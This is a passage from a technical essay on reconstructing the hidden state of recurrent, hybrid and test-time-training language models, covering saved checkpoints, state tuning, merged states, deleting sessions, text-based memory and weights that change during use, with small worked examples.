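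Suppose the invented model receives the input 4 on Monday, 0 on Tuesday, and 1, 0, 1 on Wednesday. Its state is 4 after Monday, 2 after Tuesday and 1.5 after Wednesday. If the Monday and Tuesday inputs had been swapped, its state would have been 4 at the start of Wednesday and 1.75 at the end.

A checkpoint cuts the chain. Anyone who has the state from Tuesday night needs only Wednesday's record.

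With a hybrid model like Qwen3.5-9B, the reader also has to know what the operator saved. If the operator kept both the recurrent state and the key-value cache, the new session continues the old text. If the operator kept only the recurrent state to save space, the attention layers start the new session with an empty cache. To reproduce this second case, a replay must run the old session, clear the cache but keep the recurrent state, and then run the new session. Joining the two transcripts into one text would give the wrong state.

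### Training a model to start from a used state

Recurrent models usually start each training text with a state of all zeros, so a state carried over from an earlier session may be unlike any they have learned to use. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu studied this problem in long texts. The official Mamba-2 models were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, and their predictions can get much worse beyond that length. In the smallest model, the spread of the numbers in the state almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suggest that such models fail because they reach states that never occurred in training.

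To test this, they trained three Mamba-2 models for another 100 steps, using four kinds of initial state:

| Initial state in training | Result on long texts |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better for the 370-million-weight model, no success with 780 million or 1.3 billion |
| Noise matched to the mean and spread of real final states | Much better for the two smaller models, no success with 1.3 billion |
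| Final state of an unrelated text ("State Passing") | All three models worked up to 32,000 tokens |
| Final state of the previous part of the same text | All three models worked up to 32,000 tokens |

Training with State Passing for 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, extended the range to 128,000 tokens. Unrelated text worked about as well as the real earlier text, which supports the idea that the models mainly needed training with realistic states.

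The experiments used long texts rather than separate conversations, but a model also starts from another text's final state when an operator loads a saved session. In the passkey test, the 780-million-parameter model, after fine-tuning from noisy initial states, could find a five-digit number anywhere in a text of 256,000 tokens. A reader without the first session might therefore lack a specific fact that the model can still use from its inherited state.

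A model can also depend on old text without using it well. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared the next-token probabilities $q$ after a full text with the probabilities $q'$ when the model received only the later part:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x} |q(x) - q'(x)|$$

The result is 0 if the early part makes no difference and 1 if the two predictions have nothing in common. For the official 1.3-billion-parameter model, the first tokens of an 8,192-token text made a large difference. State Passing reduced this difference, which suggests that much of the dependence on early text was a flaw left by training. Whatever the cause, someone who tries to recover the state without the early text will predict the unmodified model's output badly.

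### A state that replaces the conversation

Haq (2026), in *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models*, describes a system in which earlier turns reach the model only through a saved state. It adds trained components to GPT-2 small, whose 124 million weights stay fixed. The state $z_t$ has 64 numbers and starts at zero. After each completed turn, the system does the following:

1. GPT-2 reads the turn by itself, and an encoder condenses the result into a vector $e_t$.
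2. A GRU, a small recurrent network, computes the new state, $z_{t+1} = \text{GRU}(e_t, z_t)$.
3. Another component converts the new state into adjustments to how GPT-2 processes the next message. In the most accurate version, the state controls the strength of a set of small, trained changes to the weights.

For the main test, Haq chose a secret code from 44, 19, 93 and 90 and gave the system three clues, one per turn, such as "My codeword is greater than 58." In the fourth turn, the user asked for the code, and GPT-2's context contained only that question.

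The system picked the right code 89.1% of the time, using clues that were no longer in its context. A fine-tuned GPT-2 that could read all the clues scored 88.0%. With 64 test conversations, the difference amounts to less than one conversation, so the two did about equally well. When Haq reset the state to zero before the question, accuracy fell to 31.2%, no better than always giving the same answer. Replacing the state with one from a different conversation gave 33.9%.

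The state was much worse at storing an exact word. In a second test, the user stated a code word that had not appeared in training and then asked for it. The three main versions ranked the right word first among 64 candidates in 37 to 45% of cases, compared with 1.6% by chance, but they almost never wrote it, while the model with the full text always did. The main test may have been easier because the same four codes appeared in training. Haq also notes that the experiments cover at most four turns, so they don't show how long the state would stay useful.

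A reader can recover this state from the full history of turns, because the state is a deterministic function of that history, but not from the context alone. The reader also needs to know where each turn began and ended, since the encoder reads each one separately, and which turns updated the state (the final question did not). Haq also outlines a version that draws each new state at random, but hasn't tested it. For that version, the record would also have to include the random noise, since the turns don't reveal it.

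Other recent designs carry vectors past the end of the context. *LiveMem* (2026) combines attention over a limited window with a recurrent path that holds information from text that has left the window. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (2026) updates a bank of vectors after every turn, by the rule $P_t = \text{Write}(P_{t-1}, Z_t)$, where $Z_t$ is the encoded turn. A companion paper, *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026), tests a similar memory over 30 sessions, and recomputing the final bank would require the text of all 30.

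*ThinkFlow* (2026) argues for this kind of memory on the grounds that text summaries lose subtle information about how a user behaves. That may be right, but a user can't read a vector to check whether it is accurate.

### Learned initial states

An initial state can also come from training. In the invented model, suppose a developer wants the inputs 1, 0, 1 to end at 1.5 and may change only $h_0$. The squared error is

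$$E = \big(\tfrac{1}{8}h_0 + 1.25 - 1.5\big)^2$$

At $h_0 = 0$, its slope is $-\tfrac{1}{16}$. One step of gradient descent with step size 32 moves $h_0$ against the slope, to $h_0 = 2$. The Monday and Tuesday sessions produced the same state, but here no conversation led to it. If the model only ever received zeros and ones, no transcript could lead to it, because the state would always stay below 2.

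In *Adaptable Symbolic Music Infilling with MIDI-RWKV* (2025), Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier used this method, called state tuning, to adapt a music model to a particular style. RWKV is a family of recurrent networks whose state, like Mamba-2's, consists of matrices. The music model has 12 layers with six heads each, and every head holds a 64 by 64 matrix, so the initial state has 294,912 numbers. Training them on 99 songs took about four minutes, while the model's 35 million weights stayed fixed. On several tasks with little training data, they report better results than with LoRA, a standard way of adapting the weights. They trace the idea of learning the initial state back to the 1990s. *State Tuning* (2025) applies the method to RWKV-7 language models.

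The transformer equivalent is prefix tuning, which trains key and value vectors that sit at the front of the cache as if they came from earlier tokens. A Cartridge is a cache trained this way to stand in for a long document. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) explains how to make one. The model generates questions and answers about the document, and training adjusts the vectors until the model makes nearly the same predictions with the Cartridge as with the relevant part of the document in its context. The Cartridge takes up 10 to 100 times fewer positions than the document. *Cartridges* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that a user can also join several Cartridges and ask questions about all the documents at once.

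A Cartridge can't be recovered from its document alone, because it also depends on the generated questions and the course of training. Running the model over the document produces only the ordinary cache, like those in Pustovit's Knowledge Packs. In principle, someone could repeat the training with the same data, order, random seed and settings, but rounding differences might still change the result slightly. Keeping the vector itself is much easier. At four bytes a number, the music model's initial state takes 1.2 megabytes, and every session that uses that style can start from it.

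### Mixed and edited states

Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024), in *State Soup*, stored the states of Mamba-2.8b after it read examples of different tasks, then combined them by weighted addition. They found preliminary evidence that the mixtures improved the model's predictions and task performance. *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models* (2025) merged the states of documents that Mamba-2 read separately. Models trained with these merged states could answer questions that required facts from several documents.

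A mixed state generally differs from the state a model reaches by reading the same texts in sequence. Suppose one document consists of the input 3 and another of the input 1. If the invented model reads each document separately, starting from zero, it ends in states 3 and 1, which average to 2. If it reads 3 and then 1, it ends in state 2.5, and if it reads 1 and then 3, it ends in state 3.5.

*PICASO* (2025) describes a method that is meant to stay closer to ordinary reading. It first calculates what the state of a single layer would be if the documents came one after another. In the example, it halves the first document's state and adds the second's. It then averages over different orders, so that no document counts more because it came last, which gives 3 here. Ten documents have about 3.6 million possible orders, but with a shortcut, the average takes less computation than a single pass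 over the combined text.

To recompute a mixed state, a reader needs the text that produced each component and the exact method of combining them, including the weights and any order that matters. The record should also include any edits to a saved state, such as Pustovit's edits to cached values.

You can't tell from the finished state which of these methods produced it. A value of 2, for example, could come from two earlier sessions, a training step or an average. If there is no record of the state's origin, it is safest to keep the state itself.

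### Deleting one session from the chain

Deleting a transcript can mean erasing the file or removing its effect on the model. Erasing Monday's file leaves the state after Wednesday at 1.5, which still includes Monday's contribution. But nobody can then recompute the state after Tuesday or Wednesday from the remaining transcripts unless they have a checkpoint saved after Monday's session.

Removing the effect means giving the model the state it would have had without that session:

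| Sessions included | After Monday | After Tuesday | After Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Without Monday | – | 0 | 1.25 |
| Without Tuesday | 4 | – | 1.75 |

States from before the deleted session stay valid, but every later one can change. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, prove this for agents in general. If the unwanted information entered at step $\tau$ and the agent is now at step $T$, exact removal can take

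$$T - \tau + 1$$

recomputed steps. The proof assumes that a method can only read stored states or run the agent forward. In the worst case, no stored state from step $\tau$ onwards matches the history without the information, so the method has to compute each of them again.

Suppose an operator of Qwen3.5-9B carries only the recurrent state through 30 sessions of 10,000 tokens each. Removing one sentence from session 5 means replaying 26 sessions. Removing the whole session means replaying 25, which would take about 13 seconds at the prefill speed given earlier. The replay must start from the state at the end of session 4, and saving the state after every session would take about 1.4 GiB. The operator must also delete the saved states from session 5 onwards, because they may still contain the removed information.

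Yao and colleagues tested several ways to make transformer-based agents forget. In one test, an agent had to choose between two similar providers after the user had withdrawn an objection to one of them. An agent that had never seen the objection avoided that provider 32% of the time. After the operator deleted the stored memory, the agent still avoided it every time, because the objection remained in the running session. Removing the original message but keeping the agent's summaries reduced this to 80%. Replaying from just before the objection reduced it to 32%.

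Some memories can be edited by subtraction, so Yao and colleagues' conclusion that computation can only be replayed, not edited, is too broad. In the invented model, Monday's 4 has been halved four times by the end of Wednesday, so subtracting 0.25 from 1.5 gives the right answer, 1.25. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) applies subtraction to a trained model that stores facts by adding vectors together. Subtracting one fact's vectors cut accuracy on that fact from 82.5% to 4.3%, about the level of chance, without reducing accuracy on the other four facts in the text. However, subtraction works only if the deleted text didn't influence what the model stored later, and in the upper layers of Mamba-2 or Qwen3.5-9B, earlier text normally does.

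Replay can't always remove information carried over from an earlier session either. If the user mentioned an address on Monday and the model repeated it on Tuesday, replaying Tuesday's transcript puts the address back into the state. The operator can have the model regenerate its later answers, but can't know how the user would have replied to them.

### Memory stored as text

The best-known memory products store text, so new sessions don't inherit a hidden state. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes this memory as separate from the model, with the product inserting selected parts into the prompt. In the simplest version, which *PersistBench* (2026) says many deployed systems use, the prompt contains all the stored statements about the user, followed by the new question.

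Anthropic's Claude products carry information between sessions as text in several forms. *How Claude remembers your project* says that each session of the coding agent starts with an empty context, and that written instructions and notes carry knowledge over. *Memory tool* describes how developers can give Claude a directory of files that it can read and change. *How does Claude's memory work?* says that Claude saves individual topics during a conversation in the chat app.

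Text memory also forms a chain. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) describes it with the rule

$$M_{t+1} = \text{WRITE}(M_t, W_t, u_t, a_t)$$

where the new memory depends on the old memory, the recent conversation $W_t$, the user's message $u_t$ and the answer $a_t$. Regenerating the memory from nothing would therefore take all the earlier sessions. But to recompute the model's hidden state, a reader needs only the memory text that was in the prompt, however it came about. The text acts as a checkpoint that people can read.

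OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat doesn't automatically delete a saved memory that came from it. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) proposes recording which summaries came from which conversations, so that deleting a conversation can also delete its summaries.

Users may also not see all the text the model receives, because ChatGPT's memory summary can leave out details that the model uses. A user who has every chat and the summary may therefore still lack part of the input, though OpenAI has all of it if it logs the prompts. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post about a 2026 update, describes a background process that combines information from many conversations into a "memory state". Users can review a written summary of this state, but the post doesn't specify how the system stores it. A log of the prompts is enough for a replay if the state is text, but OpenAI would also have to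 save any vectors it includes.

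## Weights that change while the model is used

Every replay so far has used one fixed set of weights. In test-time training, the program also updates some of the model's weights by taking gradient steps on the incoming text. If the wiped model had worked this way, its weights at token 10,000 would have differed from those in its published file.

The transcript can still be enough to recover the hidden state if the weight changes depend only on the text and start from known weights. The changing weights are then another hidden state, and replaying the transcript rebuilds them with the rest. Replay becomes much harder if the operator keeps the changes after a conversation ends and uses them for the next person.

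### A gradient step as a recurrent update

Suppose a layer has a weight matrix $W$ that should turn each key into its value. Its error on the current token is

$$\ell_t(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|W k_t - v_t\|^2$$

The gradient of this loss is $(Wk_t - v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$. One step against the gradient, with learning rate $\eta$, gives

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,(W_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

and collecting the terms that contain $W_{t-1}$ gives

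$$W_t = W_{t-1}\big(I - \eta\, k_t k_t^{\top}\big) + \eta\, v_t k_t^{\top}$$

This is the Gated DeltaNet update without its decay factor, with $\eta$ in place of $\beta_t$. Yang and colleagues point out this match. Shrinking the old matrix by $\alpha_t$ before taking the gradient step gives the complete Gated DeltaNet rule. In this sense, the 24 recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B already train a set of weights on every text they process.

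For example, suppose $W$ is a single number that starts at 0, and $\eta = 0.5$. The layer receives the pairs $(k, v) = (1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$. The first step takes $W$ from 0 to 1, and the second takes it to 0.5. In the reverse order, $W$ stays at 0 and then moves to 1. A replay therefore needs the pairs in their original order, as with any recurrence. When every key is 1, the rule becomes $W_t = \tfrac{1}{2}W_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}v_t$. This is the invented model from earlier, with $\tfrac{1}{2}v_t$ as its input.

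The induction doesn't require the memory to be a single matrix. For any network and any loss that the program computes from the text, the update is

$$F(W, x) = W - \eta\, \nabla \ell(W; x)$$

A fixed rule computes the new weights from the old weights and the current input. Changing weights therefore do not, by themselves, add anything that the transcript leaves undetermined.

### What the optimizer stores

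Many training methods store more than the weights, so *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the hidden state as everything the learner stores, including its optimizer's state.

Momentum shows why this matters. An optimizer with momentum mixes part of its previous direction into each new step, for example

$$m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, m_t$$

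where $g_t$ is the gradient. With the pairs from before, the first gradient is −2, so $m$ becomes −2 and $W$ becomes 1. The second gradient is 1, which cancels the remaining −1 of momentum, so $W$ stays at 1.

Suppose an operator saved a checkpoint after the first pair but kept only $W$. Continuing from it with zero momentum gives 0.5 instead of 1. Replaying from the beginning avoids this error because it also rebuilds the momentum.

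### Three designs

Sun and colleagues introduced TTT layers, which replace the attention layers in a language model. The hidden state of each layer is the weights of a small model, which is a matrix in TTT-Linear and a two-layer network in TTT-MLP. The small model's loss measures how well it predicts a value from a key, as in the derivation above. Ordinary training fixes both the matrices that compute the keys and values and the starting weights $W_0$, which are the same for every new text.

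*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) instead trains part of an otherwise fairly ordinary transformer whose attention layers have a window of about 8,000 tokens. About every 1,000 tokens, the program takes a gradient step on the model's next-token prediction error. The text already contains the correct next tokens, so the update needs no outside information.

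Updating the weights during use can give memory even to a model with no attention, which otherwise predicts each token from the previous one alone. If the program makes the model predict the second token from the first and then takes a gradient step on the error, the weights store some information about the first token that later predictions can use. Tandon and colleagues found that these updates helped only slightly when ordinary training had ignored them, but worked almost as well as full attention when that training had chosen starting weights that would perform well after the updates.

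The full design, called TTT-E2E, updates only the last quarter of the model's blocks. Each of these blocks has one feed-forward layer that changes and another that stays fixed, so that the updates don't erase what the model learned in training.

ParaTTT, from Loo and colleagues, is a 2026 successor to TTT-MLP. The three designs compare as follows:

| Design | Weights that change | Loss | Tokens per gradient step |
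|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-MLP | A small two-layer network in each head | Error in predicting a value from its key | 16 |
| TTT-E2E | One feed-forward layer in each of the last quarter of blocks | Error in predicting the next token | About 1,000 |
| ParaTTT | A small two-layer network in each head | Error in predicting a value from its key | 1 |

All three go back to the same starting weights for each new text.

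Titans, from 2025, also trains its memory to predict values from keys, but it adds momentum and weight decay, so a checkpoint of its memory has to include the momentum. LaCT updates its weights once every several thousand tokens and relies on attention for nearby text. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) takes its training signal from the next token, as TTT-E2E does. It avoids computing the full gradient through every layer it changes, because that would take a lot of computation and prevent the program from processing a chunk of tokens in parallel.

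These states can be large. In a TTT-E2E model with 760 million weights, 88 million change, which is about 350 megabytes at four bytes a number. The text still determines every one of these weights, but they don't necessarily preserve the text. In a version with three billion weights, TTT-E2E kept pace with full attention at predicting text as the context grew to 128,000 tokens. But it scored 6% at finding a passkey in a text of that length, compared with 99% for full attention.

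Tandon and colleagues also suggest that a future model could write a filtered or rephrased version of recent text, or a review of older text, and train on that. If the user never sees these passages, they are hidden input, like the hidden reasoning discussed earlier, and the weights might not be recoverable from the transcript.

### Why the batch size matters

Taking a gradient step after every token is slow because each gradient depends on the weights from the previous step. TTT-MLP therefore processes tokens in batches of 16. It computes every gradient in a batch using the weights from the start of that batch, so it can compute all 16 at once.

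Batching changes the result, even in exact arithmetic. If the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 0) are in one batch, again with $W_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.5$, their gradients at $W = 0$ are −2 and 0. The program adds them and takes one step, to $W = 1$, whereas updating token by token gave $W = 0.5$.

Tandon and colleagues point out that the chunk size in Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet affects only how well the program uses the hardware. In test-time training, the batch size is part of the update rule and can greatly affect the model's predictions. When Sun and colleagues split texts of 2,048 tokens into batches of 16 tokens instead of treating each text as one batch, a small model's perplexity fell from 14.05 to 12.35.

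Someone replaying the text must therefore use the original batch size and put the batch boundaries in the same places. The model's code normally specifies both. TTT-MLP uses different calculations for prefill and decode, but they are mathematically equivalent, so their results can differ only by rounding.

A checkpoint saved in the middle of a batch has to contain both the current weight and the weight from the start of the batch. In the example, the weight after the first pair is 1, but the program will still compute the second gradient at the starting weight, 0. Someone who saved only the current weight would compute that gradient at 1 and get 0.5 instead of the correct value, 1.

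TTT-E2E has a similar issue, with longer batches. During decoding, it takes a training step only after the generated tokens fill a batch. If a batch is 1,024 tokens, then after 10,000 tokens the program has taken nine steps, covering the first 9,216. The other 784 tokens haven't changed the weights yet and affect the model only through attention. To continue correctly from a checkpoint, the program needs the changed weights, the attention cache and enough information to train on those 784 tokens later.

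### One text with two states in ParaTTT

ParaTTT is meant to avoid the compromise of large batches. Its goal is a gradient step after every token, but with a fast prefill. The earlier shortcut for parallel scans doesn't apply, because the memory is a nonlinear network and each gradient depends on the current weights in a complicated way. So during prefill, the program starts with a guess and improves it:

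1. It guesses that the gradients in the memory's hidden layer are zero at every token.
2. Given those guesses, the hidden layer's weights follow a linear recurrence, which the program can solve for all tokens in parallel.
3. It computes the output layer of the memory with the Gated DeltaNet rule and finds the error at every token.
4. It passes the errors back through the hidden layer, which gives a better estimate of the gradients. It then moves its guess 80% of the way to that estimate.
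5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, usually for two rounds in total, and then computes the final state.

During decode, there is only one new token at a time, so the program takes the exact gradient step and doesn't need to guess.

A simplified version with one number shows the consequences. Let all keys be 1 and let the values be 2, 0 and 2, with $W_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.5$ as before. Each round computes all three gradients at the weights from the previous round and moves the guess all the way to the new estimate. (A memory this simple has an exact scan and wouldn't need the method.)

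| Method | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 1 round | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prefill, 2 rounds | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prefill, 3 rounds | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Token by token | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

With two rounds, prefill ends at 1, while decode ends at 1.25. Both processed the same three tokens from the same starting weight, and neither made a rounding error. As with Newton's method earlier, each round makes at least one more token exact. The real method moves only 80% of the way each round, so it never becomes exact. After two rounds, 4% of the initial error in the hidden-layer gradient remains even at the first token.

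The proof that the same inputs give the same state still holds, but prefill and decode are now two different functions $F$. The reader has to know which one the program applied to each token.

Loo and colleagues measured how much this matters in trained models. They prefilled the first part of a document with two rounds, then processed the rest with the exact rule, one token at a time. For comparison, they prefilled the whole document. The table shows how much higher the perplexity on the second part was with the exact rule:

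| Model | 256 tokens, then about 3,800 | 8,000, then 8,000 | 16,000, then 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million weights | 2.4% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 4.6% | 6.4% | 10.4% |
| 1.3 billion weights, varied rounds in training | 0.9% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

Both runs used the text of the document, so no difference in wording could build up.

They also processed whole documents with each method and compared the most probable next token at every position. For the ordinary 1.3-billion-weight model, the two methods agreed at 89.5% of positions in documents of 4,000 tokens and at 86.8% in documents of 32,000. At those rates, a text of 10,000 tokens would have more than 1,000 disagreements, compared with 70 to 100 for Gated DeltaNet, where only rounding differs.

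Ten rounds of prefill raised the agreement to 94.7% at 4,000 tokens and 92.3% at 32,000. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the unfinished approximation, since more rounds wouldn't remove ordinary rounding errors. The tests used only 8 to 16 documents for each length, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast with Gated DeltaNet is too large to be due to chance in which documents were sampled.

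Although the prefill only approximates the exact rule, the two-round prefill gave lower perplexity for every model and length in this comparison, probably because the models had trained with an approximate prefill. More rounds can also make results worse. On a test of finding facts in web pages, the ordinary 1.3-billion-weight model scored 62.8% with two rounds and 44.4% with ten. Varying the number of rounds in training made the model much less sensitive to this choice.

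To rebuild a state, the replay must process the tokens the same way the original run did. If the wiped model was a ParaTTT model that read a prompt of 8,000 tokens and wrote 2,000, the replay must prefill the 8,000 with two rounds and then step through the 2,000 one at a time. Prefilling all 10,000 would be faster but would produce a different state. If the model was an agent that received a tool's output halfway through, the replay must switch back to prefill for that output.

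Where a server splits a long prompt can also affect the result. If the server in the simplified example had prefilled the first two pairs and then the third, with two rounds each time, the first pass would have ended at exactly 0.5 and the second at 1.25. A single pass over all three ended at 1. The transcript doesn't show where the splits were, so the operator has to log them along with the number of rounds.

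### When updates outlast a conversation

An operator could also skip the reset and start each conversation from the weights the last one left. Suppose Alice's conversation contributes the pair (1, 2) and Bob's contributes (1, 0), with the same starting weight and learning rate as before. Alice's conversation leaves the weight at 1, so Bob's ends at 0.5. If Bob replays his own conversation from the published weight of 0, he gets 0.

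Bob's transcript contains everything he and the model wrote, but recovering the hidden state also requires Alice's conversation, which he will probably never have permission to read. If the operator instead gave each user a separate copy of the changing weights, the chain would contain only that user's own sessions, as with the saved states in the previous section.

The weights can also depend on things that don't appear in any conversation. Suppose the operator takes a gradient step only when a user clicks "thumbs up". The weight is then 1 if Alice clicked it and 0 if she didn't, although the text of her conversation is the same in both cases. Even someone with every user's transcript couldn't tell which weights Bob's conversation started from.

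To recompute weights that carry over in this way, the operator needs a log of:

- the starting weights
- all the training data, in order, including text from other users
- the composition of each batch, because two examples in one batch can give a different result from the same two in separate batches
- the optimizer's settings and its state at the start of the log
- the random seeds, which can determine how the program shuffles examples or which answers it samples for training
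- any outside reward, such as ratings, test results or scores from another model

As in any replay, the operator must also use the same program and round in the same way. Rounding can matter more here than in an ordinary replay because training may amplify small differences. In the scalar rule, for instance, each step multiplies the gap between two runs by $1 - \eta k^2$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and a key of 3, this factor is −3.5, so the gap becomes 3.5 times as large in one step.

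The training recipe that Loo and colleagues published for their 1.3-billion-weight model is a real example of most of this list. They trained the model in the ordinary way, before anyone used it, but an operator who kept training during use would have to record the same kinds of information:

| Item | Record for the 1.3-billion-weight ParaTTT model |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Those of an untrained Gated DeltaNet model of the same size, plus new weights for the memory |
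| Data | 100 billion tokens from the SlimPajama dataset, in the same order for every model |
| Batches | Sequences of 4,096 tokens, about half a million tokens per step, for 190,000 steps |
| Optimizer | AdamW, with a peak learning rate of 0.0004 after 1,024 warm-up steps |
| Random seed | 42 |
| Outside reward | None |

The team trained this model on two machines and had to divide the data so that the order matched that of the single-machine runs. A log of only the dataset and the seed could therefore fail to show a difference in order.

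For a model that learns from its users, the data would be the hardest item to keep. SlimPajama is a fixed public dataset that anyone can download again, but the operator may hold the only copy of a private conversation. If the operator deletes that copy at the user's request, nobody can recompute the later weights from the log.

### Saving the weights instead

Even with a complete log, repeating the training can take a long time. Loo and colleagues trained their smaller model on 15.7 billion tokens, at 37,900 tokens a second on eight graphics processors. Repeating that run would take almost five days, while loading the finished weights from a disk takes seconds.

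An operator who wants to replay conversations should therefore save the weights themselves. Like a checkpoint of a hidden state, a saved version removes the need to recompute what came before it, so the operator can replay Bob's conversation without Alice's conversation or her rating.

The storage this takes depends on how often the weights change. One copy of Qwen3.5-9B takes about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If the operator updated the model once a day, a year of versions would take about 6.6 terabytes, which a company that runs such a model could easily afford. With an update after each of 100,000 conversations a day, full copies would take 1.8 petabytes a day. The operator could instead save only the weights that changed, or save occasional full copies and a log of the updates in between.

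The operator also has to record when each version came into use, because an update can happen in the middle of a conversation. Suppose the invented model, $h_t = \tfrac{1}{2}h_{t-1} + x_t$, has processed the inputs 1 and 0, so its state is 0.5. An update then changes the factor from one half to one quarter, and the next input is 1. The new state is $\tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 0.5 + 1 = 1.125$. Replaying all three inputs with the old factor gives 1.25, and replaying them with the new factor gives 1.0625. Only a replay that changes the factor after the second input gives the right state.
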